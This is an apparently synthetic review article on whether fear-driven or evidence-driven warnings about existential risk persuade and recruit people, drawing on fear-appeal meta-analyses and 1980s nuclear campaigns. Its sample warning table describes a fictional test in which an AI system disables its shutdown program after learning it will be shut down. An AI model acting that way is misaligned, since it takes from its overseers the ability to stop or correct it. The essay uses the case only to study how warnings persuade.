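# Fear and evidence in warnings about existential risk: effects on credibility and recruitment

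## What makes a warning fear-driven or evidence-driven

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are among the usual candidates, and scientists, campaigners and heads of companies have warned the public about them. A speaker can try to frighten the audience, set out the reasons for expecting the catastrophe, or do both. People who work on these risks disagree about which approach is most convincing, which keeps the public's trust and which recruits people to help. They disagree partly because they use words differently. Critics who call a warning "alarmist" may mean that it is frightening, that it lacks support or that it sets a deadline, and a warning can have any one of these features without the others.

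Extinction alone is not an adequate definition of existential risk. The philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. A collapse from which the survivors never recover should also count, because it would destroy most of the same future.

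### Fear and urgency

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade by making the audience afraid of a described harm. Most of the research concerns health. The word "fear" is ambiguous in this research, so Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, separate depicted fear, which is a property of the text, from the fear that readers feel. They needed the distinction because only 71 of the 248 studies they pooled had measured anyone's fear.

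The communication scholar O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argued that researchers should define fear appeals by their content and stop defining them by their effect. If a strong fear appeal is defined as whatever frightens people, then advising a campaigner to use one doesn't tell them how to write it. Frightening content also only partly predicts how much fear people report. *Confounds in Fear Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Rodriguez, 1995) cites a 1984 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Boster and Mongeau, in which the average correlation between the two was 0.36, with single studies ranging from 0.17 to 0.81. A correlation of 0.36 means that the content accounted for about 13% of the variation in how frightened people said they were.

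This research focuses mainly on two features of a message's content, severity (how bad the harm is) and susceptibility (how likely it is to reach the reader). Tannenbaum and colleagues illustrate both with messages about breast cancer from an older study. The low-susceptibility wording said that one woman in fourteen will develop the disease. The high-susceptibility wording gave the same statistic and added "You also run that risk!" The high-severity wording compared breast cancer with cancer of the uterus, from which 90% to 95% of patients recover. The low-severity wording mentioned that doctors can cure some cases if they find them early, and compared breast cancer with lung cancer, which kills 90%. The susceptibility wordings therefore differed only in how they addressed the reader, but the severity wordings also differed in the facts they gave. To separate the effect of fear from the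 effect of information, a researcher needs pairs of messages that give the same facts.

In an urgency appeal, the speaker calls for action because little time is left. Urgency and fear often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An official can remind voters that registration closes on Friday without frightening them, and a description of nuclear winter can terrify people without mentioning a deadline. A speaker who appeals to urgency also makes a claim about dates, which can be proved wrong as time passes.

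### Arguments and two kinds of evidence

In an explicit argument, the speaker states the premises and the evidence so that the audience can check them. Boster and Mongeau, whose account Rodriguez adopts, treat a properly built fear appeal as an argument too: you are vulnerable to a threat; if you are vulnerable, you should act to reduce the danger; to reduce it, you must accept these recommendations; therefore you should accept them. Many frightening messages leave out the support for the first premise, that the threat is real, or for the third, that the recommended response would work. The third bears on perceived efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that one can help carry it out.

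An explicit argument can still be a bad one. Psychologists long defined a strong argument as one that prompts favourable thoughts in people who attend to it. O'Keefe objects to this definition, as before, because it gives no hint of how to construct such an argument. Kim (2025), in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, reviews an alternative from informal logic, in which a good argument has premises that are true, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. An audience can apply those tests when the argument is explicit.

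Kim also distinguishes between two ways of presenting evidence, and has tested the distinction in experiments with climate messages. Testimonial evidence rests on the word of an expert, an insider or an institution, as when the director of a health agency assures the public that a vaccine is safe. Demonstrative evidence comes with an account of how the finding was reached, including the data, the method and the steps that connect them. Numbers alone do not make evidence demonstrative. One of Kim's examples of testimony is a professor's report that masks cut transmission by some percentage, which gives the listener a precise figure but only the professor's word for it.

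Testimony is legitimate evidence, and most people have little else to rely on when judging claims about nuclear physics or machine learning. But the credibility of a warning based on testimony depends on what the audience thinks of the witness.

### One warning in four versions

A speaker can raise or lower the fear in a warning without changing the evidence, and vice versa. The table shows one warning about AI written four ways, with each combination of high and low fear and evidence. The test in the right-hand column is fictional and stands in for a published one.

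| | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Future AI systems could take control of human affairs, permanently. Governments should require independent safety tests before any company releases a more powerful system. | Future AI systems could take control of human affairs, permanently. Researchers gave an AI system a routine office task and left a memo among its files: staff would shut the system down that evening. In 12 of 100 runs it disabled the shutdown program. In 100 runs without the memo it never did. The full logs are public. Today's systems are too weak to hold out against their operators; more capable ones might not be. Governments should require independent safety tests before any company releases a more powerful system. |
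| Frightening | Future AI systems could take control of human affairs, permanently. If it happens in your lifetime, it happens to you. Imagine having no say in whether your children eat, and knowing that nobody will ever have a say again. Governments should require independent safety tests before any company releases a more powerful system. | The frightening text on the left, with the account of the shutdown test, word for word, placed before the recommendation. |

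All four versions make the same claim and recommendation. The lines about children raise both perceived severity and perceived susceptibility by describing what losing control would mean, but they add no evidence that it will happen. The account of the test is demonstrative evidence. A testimonial substitute would be "A professor who has built AI systems for thirty years considers the danger real." In the versions with evidence, a sceptical reader can also see the weakest part of the argument, the step from today's systems to more capable ones, while in the versions without evidence that reader can dispute only the conclusion.

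Rodriguez gave people messages about alcohol, tetanus or bicycle helmets with high or low levels of frightening content, then asked how frightened they were and how good they thought the arguments were. In his final model, fear and perceived argument quality were independent paths to attitude change for alcohol and tetanus. For helmets, the path ran through perceived argument quality. The results support using separate scales for fear and evidence, because fear and perceived argument quality can affect audiences independently. But the frightening content also influenced how good people thought the arguments were, so a writer who adds fear to a text may change its apparent quality without changing the evidence.

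### Hard cases

A physician who accurately describes what a nuclear explosion does to a city, comparing the number of burn victims with the number of hospital beds, will frighten most listeners. The talk is high on both scales. Whether it is also a fear appeal depends on the physician's intent, which outsiders cannot observe. A rough check is to delete the frightening detail and ask whether the audience can still judge the claim equally well. Listeners could not judge whether medicine would cope without the numbers of burn victims and beds, so that detail is evidence. Readers could judge whether AI systems might take control just as well if the lines about children in the table were removed, though they might grasp less vividly how bad it would be, which is the best defence of such lines. Some readers may find the shutdown test more disturbing than anything about their children. If warnings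 are classified by content, the calm version still counts as calm, and the researcher records those readers' fear as a result.

People can easily mistake a calm assertion with no support for an evidence-driven warning, because they associate a calm tone with having done the research. The warning in the top left cell of the table is as unsupported as the one beneath it. The one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk that researchers and company heads signed in 2023 has much the same form, except that its signatures serve as testimony.

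A bare "10% chance of extinction" is a conclusion, though it looks like evidence. People in AI call such a figure a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It becomes testimony when a respected person states it, and part of an explicit argument only when the speaker explains how they reached the number, what period it covers and what it assumes. The figure is also hard to place on the fear scale. Its severity is at the maximum. Its susceptibility would be low by the coding in the breast cancer study, where "one woman in fourteen" was the low version, but listeners will understand without being told that the extinction of humanity would include them.

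### Credibility and the steps of recruitment

Credibility is how far an audience judges a source competent and honest, or a message believable, but researchers agree on little beyond that. In *Believing in Credibility Measures*, Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues reviewed 259 quantitative studies published between 1951 and 2018 and found no consensus on what the concept means or how to measure it. Most of the studies distinguished between the credibility of sources, media and messages in theory, but used scales that did not reflect this distinction. *Measuring message credibility* (2016) offers a short scale on which readers rate how well the words "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a text.

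Readers' judgements of a message and of its source influence each other. According to research summarised in *Credibility as a double edged sword* (Vaccari et al., 2025), most people struggle to assess a message directly and rely on the credibility of its source instead. But a reader might still believe everything said about the shutdown test and think less of the person who brought the children into it. Researchers who asked only "do you believe this?" would miss that loss of credibility.

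Recruitment covers what happens after that, in five steps: believing the warning, ranking the issue high among one's concerns (its salience), acting once, joining a group or profession, and staying. The steps are counted separately because so many people stop between one and the next. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* describes a survey in the Netherlands in the 1980s in which 74% of people opposed the deployment of cruise missiles and 4% went to a large demonstration against it. In a related study of a petition against the missiles, 18.2% of those who intended to sign had changed their minds some months later, and 14.8% of the rest never signed. In total, about 30% of those who intended to sign did not, even though signing takes little effort.

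Stronger conviction does not always lead people who share a movement's goals to take part. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, residents set up an organisation to keep the plant shut, but only 13% of those who shared its goals took part. Of the others, 26% did not know the organisation existed, 18% cited family and personal preoccupations, and 4% denied that the problem was serious. A scarier or better-argued warning would be relevant to that 4%, and perhaps to some of the preoccupied. In *The social psychology of protest*, van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) make the general point that grievances are much more common than protest, and they note that research has yet to explain why some participants persist.

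The steps do not always come in order. *Micromobilization* also describes interviews with 34 women activists, of whom only 8 had become involved on their own initiative. Many attributed their involvement to a change of belief, but most of these women changed their beliefs after meeting people in the movement.

### A fair comparison

Suppose a campaign group tests two versions from the table against each other, the frightening one without evidence and the calm one with it. This is roughly the comparison people have in mind when they contrast alarmism with sober argument. If the calm version wins, the group can't tell whether the evidence helped or the fear hurt, because it changed both at once. Testing all four versions lets the group measure the effect of fear with and without evidence and see whether the two results agree.

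To show that one approach works better, a study needs random assignment, the same claim in each version, and a measure of behaviour as well as opinion. Without random assignment, the people who read the frightening text may have already been worried. A before-and-after survey, such as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), can show that opinions changed over an evening, but it has no comparison audience that heard the same case in a different tone.

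Holding the claim constant is difficult. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts to one of four readings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies in general, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article on AI that doesn't mention existential risk. The readings differ in author, subject and tone all at once, so any of these could explain a gap between Russell's readers and Aschenbrenner's. The table has a similar flaw. Its versions with evidence are longer, and O'Keefe mentions that readers may take length itself as a sign of better reasons. A careful experimenter would pad the short versions with neutral text and put the same speaker's name on all four.

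Opinions and feelings are poor proxies for behaviour. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment in which American parents read letters about the climate, written by an AI system as if from the future. It concludes that emotional engagement can rise in such a test without any rise in engagement with climate action. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that about 72% of Americans already believe that climate change is happening, so the project tested 17 strategies for getting people to share information and act. Researchers studying AI warnings could similarly count letters to legislators, donations or attendance at a meeting, then count again months later to see who stays involved.

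Even a good experiment comparing the four versions in the table would settle little until it was repeated with other claims about AI and with different wording. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The typical average difference was a correlation of about 0.10, which is the difference between persuading 55% and 45% of readers if half are persuaded overall. The range of results to expect from a new study usually included a reversal, in which the normally weaker option was more persuasive.

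## When frightening messages change behaviour

Psychologists have been testing frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly on smoking, dental hygiene, HIV and vaccination. On average, the messages are slightly effective. Researchers have long disagreed about whether they fail when people are frightened and cannot see what to do. This dispute matters more for warnings about human extinction than for those about dental hygiene, because people are less likely to see what they can do about extinction.

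### Witte's model

The first theorists expected moderate fear to persuade best, since too little would leave people unmoved and too much would make them turn away. Researchers dropped that theory in the 1970s for lack of evidence. By then the psychologist Howard Leventhal had proposed that a frightened person has two problems, the danger and the fear, and can work on either. A smoker who sees a frightening television advert can reduce the danger by quitting or reduce the fear by changing the channel. Leventhal never specified what determines which one a person works on, but the communication scholar Kim Witte did in 1992, with the extended parallel process model.

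Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, a shortened French version of their English review *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), describe two judgements that people make about a frightening message. People first judge how severe the threat is and how susceptible they are to it. If it seems trivial or improbable, they ignore the message. If it seems serious and likely, they become afraid, and the fear drives them to judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). People who believe both think about how to reduce the danger and usually adopt the recommendation. People who doubt one or both focus on their fear instead, and may deny the threat, avoid thinking about it, or resent the speaker for trying to manipulate them. When a message doesn't mention efficacy, people rely on past experience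 and existing beliefs to judge it.

In Witte's model, threat and efficacy multiply each other. If efficacy is near zero, more threat adds nothing to protective action, and the extra fear leads to denial or avoidance. Witte treats efficacy itself as the sum of two beliefs, that the response works and that one can carry it out. This is hard to reconcile with the model's claim that doubt about either is enough to cause denial, since in a sum, a strong belief in the response should make up for self-doubt.

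Suppose a schoolteacher reads the version without evidence of the frightening AI warning from the earlier table, finds it plausible, and becomes afraid. The warning recommends that governments require independent safety tests, but it gives her nothing to do herself and no reason to think the tests would work. She therefore draws on what she already believes about politicians and technology companies. If those beliefs are discouraging, the model predicts that she will dismiss the warning as science fiction, or put her phone down and think about something else.

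In a hypothetical longer version of the message, the teacher also learns that a bill requiring the tests goes to a committee vote on Thursday. A similar bill failed last year by one vote, and two members said afterwards that almost nobody had called them about it. A call takes two minutes, and the caller needs only a name, a town and the number of the bill. The teacher is just as frightened as before, but she can plainly make the call (self-efficacy) and has some reason to think it might matter (response efficacy). The model predicts that she is now more likely to call. However, the added details give her reason to think only that her call could affect the vote, not that the law would stop a dangerous system, including one built in another country.

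Her neighbour thinks an AI takeover is absurd, so he stops at the first judgement and has no use for the phone number. An account of the shutdown test might at least get him to the second judgement.

### What the pooled experiments found

The table compares four attempts to pool the experiments. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted attitudes, intentions and behaviour together. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) reused about half of that sample, added newer studies and left attitudes out. In *Threatening communication*, the main critics, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour, which left six.

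The effects are measured in standard deviations. With an effect of 0.29, a randomly chosen person who saw the more frightening message will score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time.

| Synthesis | Material | Average effect of a more frightening message | Role of efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Witte | Over 100 articles | Attitudes 0.28, intentions 0.22, behaviour 0.30 (converted from correlations) | Strong threat beat weak threat whether efficacy was high or low |
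| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments | Depends on efficacy | Threat had an effect of 0.31 when efficacy was high and no reliable effect when it was low |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.29 | 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.31 | 0.35 when the message said the response works, 0.18 when it didn't mention this |

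These effects are somewhat larger than the typical difference O'Keefe and Hoeken found between two ways of writing a message. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions under which fear appeals backfire and found none.

In Allen and Witte's data, however, stronger fear appeals also produced more denial, avoidance and reactance. The correlation was 0.20, higher than those with attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) or behaviour (0.15). People who reacted defensively were also less likely to accept the recommendation. A frightening campaign can therefore persuade people on average while putting some off, which should worry a campaigner who needs the trust of the whole public more than one who needs a few thousand recruits.

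Beyond a certain point, more fear seems to add nothing to a message's effect. Only 21 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples included low, middle and high levels of frightening content, and in those the high level did no better than the middle one (a difference of −0.05, with wide uncertainty). *How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* found that people reported about as much fear after experimental messages as others reported about wars and hurricanes, which suggests that ethical limits on frightening participants don't explain this result. However, Bigsby and Albarracín mention newer studies that track fear within the same person and find that persuasion rises and then falls, so the older idea that moderate fear persuades best may still have some support.

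### The quarrel over efficacy

Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should threaten people only when pilot studies show that the intervention also raises efficacy. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) went further and argued that frightening people changes their behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". Seven groups of researchers published comments, which *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists in its overview of the dispute.

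In practice the two camps give similar advice. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both of the large positive syntheses, recommended against relying on fear alone. In the American Psychological Association press release *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she suggested that training people in the skills they need would usually work better. Her later analysis with Bigsby gives that suggestion little support. Messages that taught skills or assured readers that they could manage the task did no better than messages that did neither (0.29 against 0.31). Only information that the response works made a difference. The finding is shaky because just one of the 84 manuscripts had varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy.

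The camps still dispute whether a frightening message without efficacy has no effect or a small one. They may disagree partly because leaving efficacy out of a message is different from making it low. A message about tetanus that doesn't mention how well the vaccine works will reach many readers who already believe that it works. Those readers have high efficacy, so the message seems to work through fear alone. The six experiments that Peters and colleagues accepted were designed to include groups with low efficacy. If this explanation is right, the critics' result is the better guide to warnings about AI, since few people hold any settled belief about how to prevent an AI takeover.

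There is evidence against this reading. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the fear appeal cast doubt on its own recommendation, for instance by mentioning that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. Those messages still had an average effect of 0.23. Allen and Witte also found that a strong threat with low efficacy persuaded more than a weak threat with low efficacy, which Witte's model did not predict. The two advised practitioners that strong fear appeals are effective only with equally strong efficacy messages, although their own data don't show that. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that the effects may stay positive because researchers write a more persuasive text for the frightening condition than for the comparison.

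Six experiments are too few to settle this, and the larger syntheses rely heavily on what people say they will do. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found 54 articles, most of which reported favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal, and vaccine uptake was the same for both.

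### Reactance and reminders of death

Two of the defensive reactions in Witte's model have their own theories. One is reactance, which is resistance to a message that feels like pressure on one's freedom to decide. In the standard account, controlling language ("you must stop") makes people feel that someone is taking a choice away, and they respond with anger and counterarguments. *The Nature of Psychological Reactance Revisited* (Rains, 2013) pooled 20 studies and found support for this account of how people react. It is less clear how much reactance reduces persuasion. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 health studies with 10,658 participants, set out to resolve inconsistent findings on that question. It notes that researchers have also varied in how they measure reactance and what they count as threatening language.

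An online experiment on climate messages tested frightening language separately from controlling language. *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (2024) varied the level of threat and whether the message called for changes by individuals or changes in policy. Calls on individuals made readers feel that their freedom was under threat and increased reactance. Higher threat raised fear, but it did not change the difference in how people reacted to the two kinds of call.

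People who warn about AI mostly call for regulation of a few companies, so on this evidence their warnings should provoke little reactance, at least among readers who don't work there. But a call for regulation leaves readers' freedom alone partly because it gives them nothing to do. That means they have low self-efficacy, which is a disadvantage in Witte's model.

Terror management theory holds that reminders of death cause anxiety, which people manage in two ways. At first they argue with the information or push it out of mind. Later, when death is no longer at the front of their thoughts, they protect their self-esteem and cling to their existing view of the world. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that most people dismiss warnings of extinction, and they use the theory to explain why.

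The theory is weak support for that argument. Its best-known prediction is that people who have just thought about their own death will defend their culture more strongly, for instance by preferring the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce a classic 1994 experiment of this kind with 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants. They failed, even where the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required. The failure doesn't rule out every effect of thinking about death, but it leaves the central one in doubt.

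The fear-appeal experiments bear on the question more directly, because many of the messages mention death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from terror management theory and found no support for any of them. One was that messages mentioning death should work better after a delay, once the first defences have faded. Messages that mentioned death did have a smaller effect than those that didn't when researchers measured it on the same day (0.16 against 0.34). But the two groups of studies also differed in other ways, including topic, and both averages were positive. Mentioning death may weaken a message somewhat, but these data don't suggest that it makes most people reject the message.

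### The 63-country climate trial

The largest test of a gloomy message about a global threat comes from climate research. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or a control group. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change, intended to produce negative emotions. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-checking task that paid for planting real trees.

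The gloomy text raised sharing by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but its effect on belief was small at best. The largest increase in belief was only 2.3%, from an exercise that made climate change feel closer to home. People who read the gloomy text earned fewer trees in the tree-planting task than the control group.

The trial only partly supports the conclusion that fear makes people talk instead of act. The frightening message reduced tree planting, but so did several other interventions, including some that were not frightening, and none increased it. The reduction may therefore have had little to do with fear. The evidence that the message increased sharing is stronger, and it fits Witte's model, because anyone can press a button to share, whatever they think of their power over the climate. The 12.1% gain in sharing is large for one short text and would be useful to a campaign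 that wants attention. The trial is still discouraging for recruitment, because tree planting was the only measure that required real effort.

"Fear Won't Do It" (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), an older and much smaller project, reached a similar conclusion from two studies of how people respond to images and symbols of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention and made the issue seem important, but they tended to leave people feeling distant from it or helpless. Images connected to everyday concerns engaged people more. The evidence is largely what participants said about pictures, so it cannot establish what they would have done. The findings do fit Witte's model, which predicts that people disengage when they see a large danger and no useful response.

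### From smoking to extinction

A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of lung cancer whatever other smokers do, but nobody can lower only their own risk of human extinction. The schoolteacher's call helps only if enough other people call, the bill passes, and the tests catch a dangerous system before anyone releases it. Response efficacy in her case therefore depends on what she believes about other people and later events. She could be certain that she can make the call and still think the rest has no chance of happening. The experiments on smoking and vaccination hardly tested beliefs of this kind.

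The messages in the meta-analyses closest to warnings about existential risk are a small group about the environment and society, and their results are inconsistent. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 across 11 comparisons, against 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for a category covering vaccines, other diseases and weight. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found an average of 0.24 across 13 samples, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 0.45. The 0.06 average fits the idea that fear works poorly when the response is collective, but dental hygiene, where the benefit is almost entirely private, averaged only 0.10 in the same analysis, so something else may explain it.

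Threats also differ in how readily people believe in them. Hardly anyone who reads a message about smoking doubts that smoking causes cancer, so the researchers could largely take the first of Witte's two judgements for granted. But many people think AI catastrophe is unlikely, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out. The health experiments suggest that describing the horror in more detail, as writers of extinction warnings are tempted to do, is the wrong way to answer this doubt. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that raised only severity had no reliable effect on behaviour, while messages that raised both severity and susceptibility did. Doubtful readers need evidence that extinction could happen.

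Bigsby and Albarracín conclude that anyone writing a fear appeal should always say that the recommended response works. Someone warning of an AI takeover cannot honestly do this in the same way as a doctor recommending a tetanus vaccine, because nobody has shown which measures would prevent a takeover. The person giving the AI warning can honestly offer evidence of what a response does immediately, such as how calls affect a committee vote, and argue that it would help prevent a takeover while admitting that this is uncertain. No experiment in these syntheses tested whether such a qualified promise is enough to keep frightened people from turning away from the warning.

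Fear appeals that recommended doing something once had twice the effect of those that recommended a repeated behaviour (0.43 against 0.21 in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis). This is encouraging for warnings that ask people to sign a petition or make a phone call. It gives less reason to rely on fear when asking people to change career or to join a group and stay in it, since these are more like taking up exercise than getting a vaccination.

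Nearly all of these figures come from people who had agreed to sit through the message. About half of Bigsby and Albarracín's samples were aged 18 to 22. Allen and Witte observed that researchers did not know whether ordinary television viewers watch a frightening advertisement or switch channels at once. People can avoid a warning about extinction in the same way, but the climate trial's result for sharing suggests that gloomy messages may spread widely. The nuclear and climate campaigns provide field evidence on whether such messages recruit anyone.

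## What alarm achieved and cost in nuclear and climate campaigns

Campaigns against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s show how frightening messages work outside the laboratory, where people can ignore them and opponents can respond. The campaigns' effects are hard to isolate because the news was also frightening people at the time.

### The physicians and the Freeze

Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), an American doctors' organisation founded in 1961, had been losing members for more than a decade when the Australian paediatrician Helen Caldicott revived it in 1978. In her standard speech, which activists called the "bombing run", she described what a small warhead would do to the audience's own town. In April 1981, when she told 180 people in San Francisco that they were living on a "terminally ill planet", PSR had about 4,000 members, according to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF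 History* (1981). D Magazine later put the membership above 30,000.

Events helped Caldicott. The National Library of Medicine's *Biography* of her links PSR's jump in membership to the Three Mile Island accident. A source in the Los Angeles Times (1990) also credited the accident, along with how the country's leaders talked about nuclear war. One Reagan administration official had said that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years, so many people in Caldicott's audiences must have been afraid before she spoke.

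The largest movement of the period formed around a policy proposal by Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, a sympathetic history, reports that 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for this "freeze" in March 1982. It also reports that nearly a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June, although Overpeck cites estimates of 500,000 to 750,000. Campaigners collected more than 2.3 million signatures, and that autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Nukewatch's *New York City, 1982* puts the turnout in those votes at about 18 million, with 60% in favour.

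Support for a nuclear freeze averaged 72% across five polls in 1983, almost the same as in 1982. In between, Reagan had told the public that foreign agents helped start the campaign, a charge the FBI's report did not support. His attacks therefore did the proposal little visible harm, though the polls didn't measure trust in the campaigners.

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that 77% of Americans backed a mutual freeze, but most never signed a petition, wrote to a politician or joined a group. Activists' opinions were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's, but unlike most people, they thought about nuclear war often, pictured it in concrete detail and believed that citizens could prevent it. Survivalists, who stocked shelters, also thought nuclear war fairly probable, but they believed that people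 could survive it, not prevent it. Each group did what it thought would work, which fits Witte's model. However, activism may also make people feel effective, and surveys taken at a single time can't show whether the belief or the activism came first.

By the mid-1980s some campaigners had turned against the "bombing run" speech. In *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986), Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti recount how PSR's executive director decided that its time had passed after a listener interrupted to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" Sandman and Valenti argued that most Americans had become numb to the threat and that more fear would numb them further. They thought the Freeze attracted millions in 1982 because it offered credible hope. Thousands of activists traced their involvement to a Caldicott speech, they acknowledged, but they suspected that those people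 had never been numb. They had no direct measurements of this and called it a wager.

*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes surveys of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984, in which Diamond and Bachman found no correlation between worrying about nuclear war and despairing over it. Students who worried often were more interested in politics and more inclined to take part. Students who expected annihilation were less interested and felt more alienated from their communities. Campaigners would want to cause worry without despair, but the surveys don't show whether any message can do that.

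The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) dates the nuclear freeze movement's peak to the New York demonstration. The Senate rejected a freeze resolution in 1983, Reagan won re-election the next year, and the press lost interest. Sandman and Valenti observed that by 1985 many recruits could no longer place their hopes in the freeze and some had stopped campaigning. Losing faith that campaigning would work explains this decline at least as well as exhaustion with fear does.

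Wittner nevertheless credits the movement with changing policy. In April 1982, shortly after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began to say publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The timing makes it plausible that the movement had some influence on his rhetoric. The arms treaties are harder to attribute to it, because they also required Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and said he had taken up ideas from the peace movement. Even if Wittner is right, the pressure on Reagan came from a popular demand and millions of votes, and nobody can say how many of those votes came from fear.

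### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors die of radiation sickness in a nearby town. About 100 million people watched. Overpeck describes how Freeze groups spent months preparing viewing parties, discussion guides and telephone lines because they expected the film to bring in recruits. Conservatives expected it to cause mass hysteria. It did neither, and the hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet.

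*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey of 510 people shortly before the film's broadcast and 418 later the same evening. Support for a mutual freeze did not change, nor did opinions about how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. The one significant shift favoured Reagan. The proportion who declined to say whether he or Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. A later account of the research, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. But Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film to present the administration's policy as the answer to it, so some respondents may have been reacting to him.

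Interviews on the same night cannot detect slower changes. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of survival lower, and felt less able to help prevent a war. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to do something against it, especially if they had watched the film. This does not fit easily with Witte's model, in which frightened people are less likely to act when they feel unable to reduce the threat.

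This result is open to doubt. Fiske, whose review drew on earlier reports of the same research, concluded that the film had not affected people's sense of political efficacy. Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched, so the weeks of publicity may have mattered as much as the film.

According to Fiske, more than a dozen studies looked for a change in policy preferences after the film, and none found one. The extra attention to nuclear war faded within several weeks. Some viewers contacted PSR and other antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information, but Congress did not receive a flood of letters or calls. The studies provide little evidence about how many of the viewers who contacted these groups went on to join.

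Polls that Powell collected suggest that events frightened people more than the film did. In June 1983, 51% of Americans said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war. In late September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, 59% did. In December, after the film, the figure was 60%.

The film may still have mattered through its effect on Reagan. He saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" (quoted in Mental Floss). Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) credits the film with helping to shift American strategy. Overpeck disagrees, because Reagan still deployed new missiles in Europe. By the time of the broadcast, Reagan had also been saying for a year and a half that nobody could win a nuclear war. In the same diary entry, he wrote that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent, so the film appears to have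 strengthened a view he already held.

### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan had given the public another reason to fear nuclear war. He and four colleagues had calculated how its smoke and dust would affect the climate. Explosions at ground level throw up fine dust, and burning cities produce black smoke. Both absorb sunlight high in the air, which warms the upper atmosphere and leaves the ground dark and cold. For several dozen possible wars, the team estimated how much smoke and dust there would be, how much light would get through, and how long the particles would take to fall.

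*Nuclear winter* (1983), a scientific paper by Turco, Toon and colleagues, reports that wars of several thousand megatons could cut average light to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons exploded over cities might cause months of frost. The paper describes its results as "necessarily imprecise" in the abstract.

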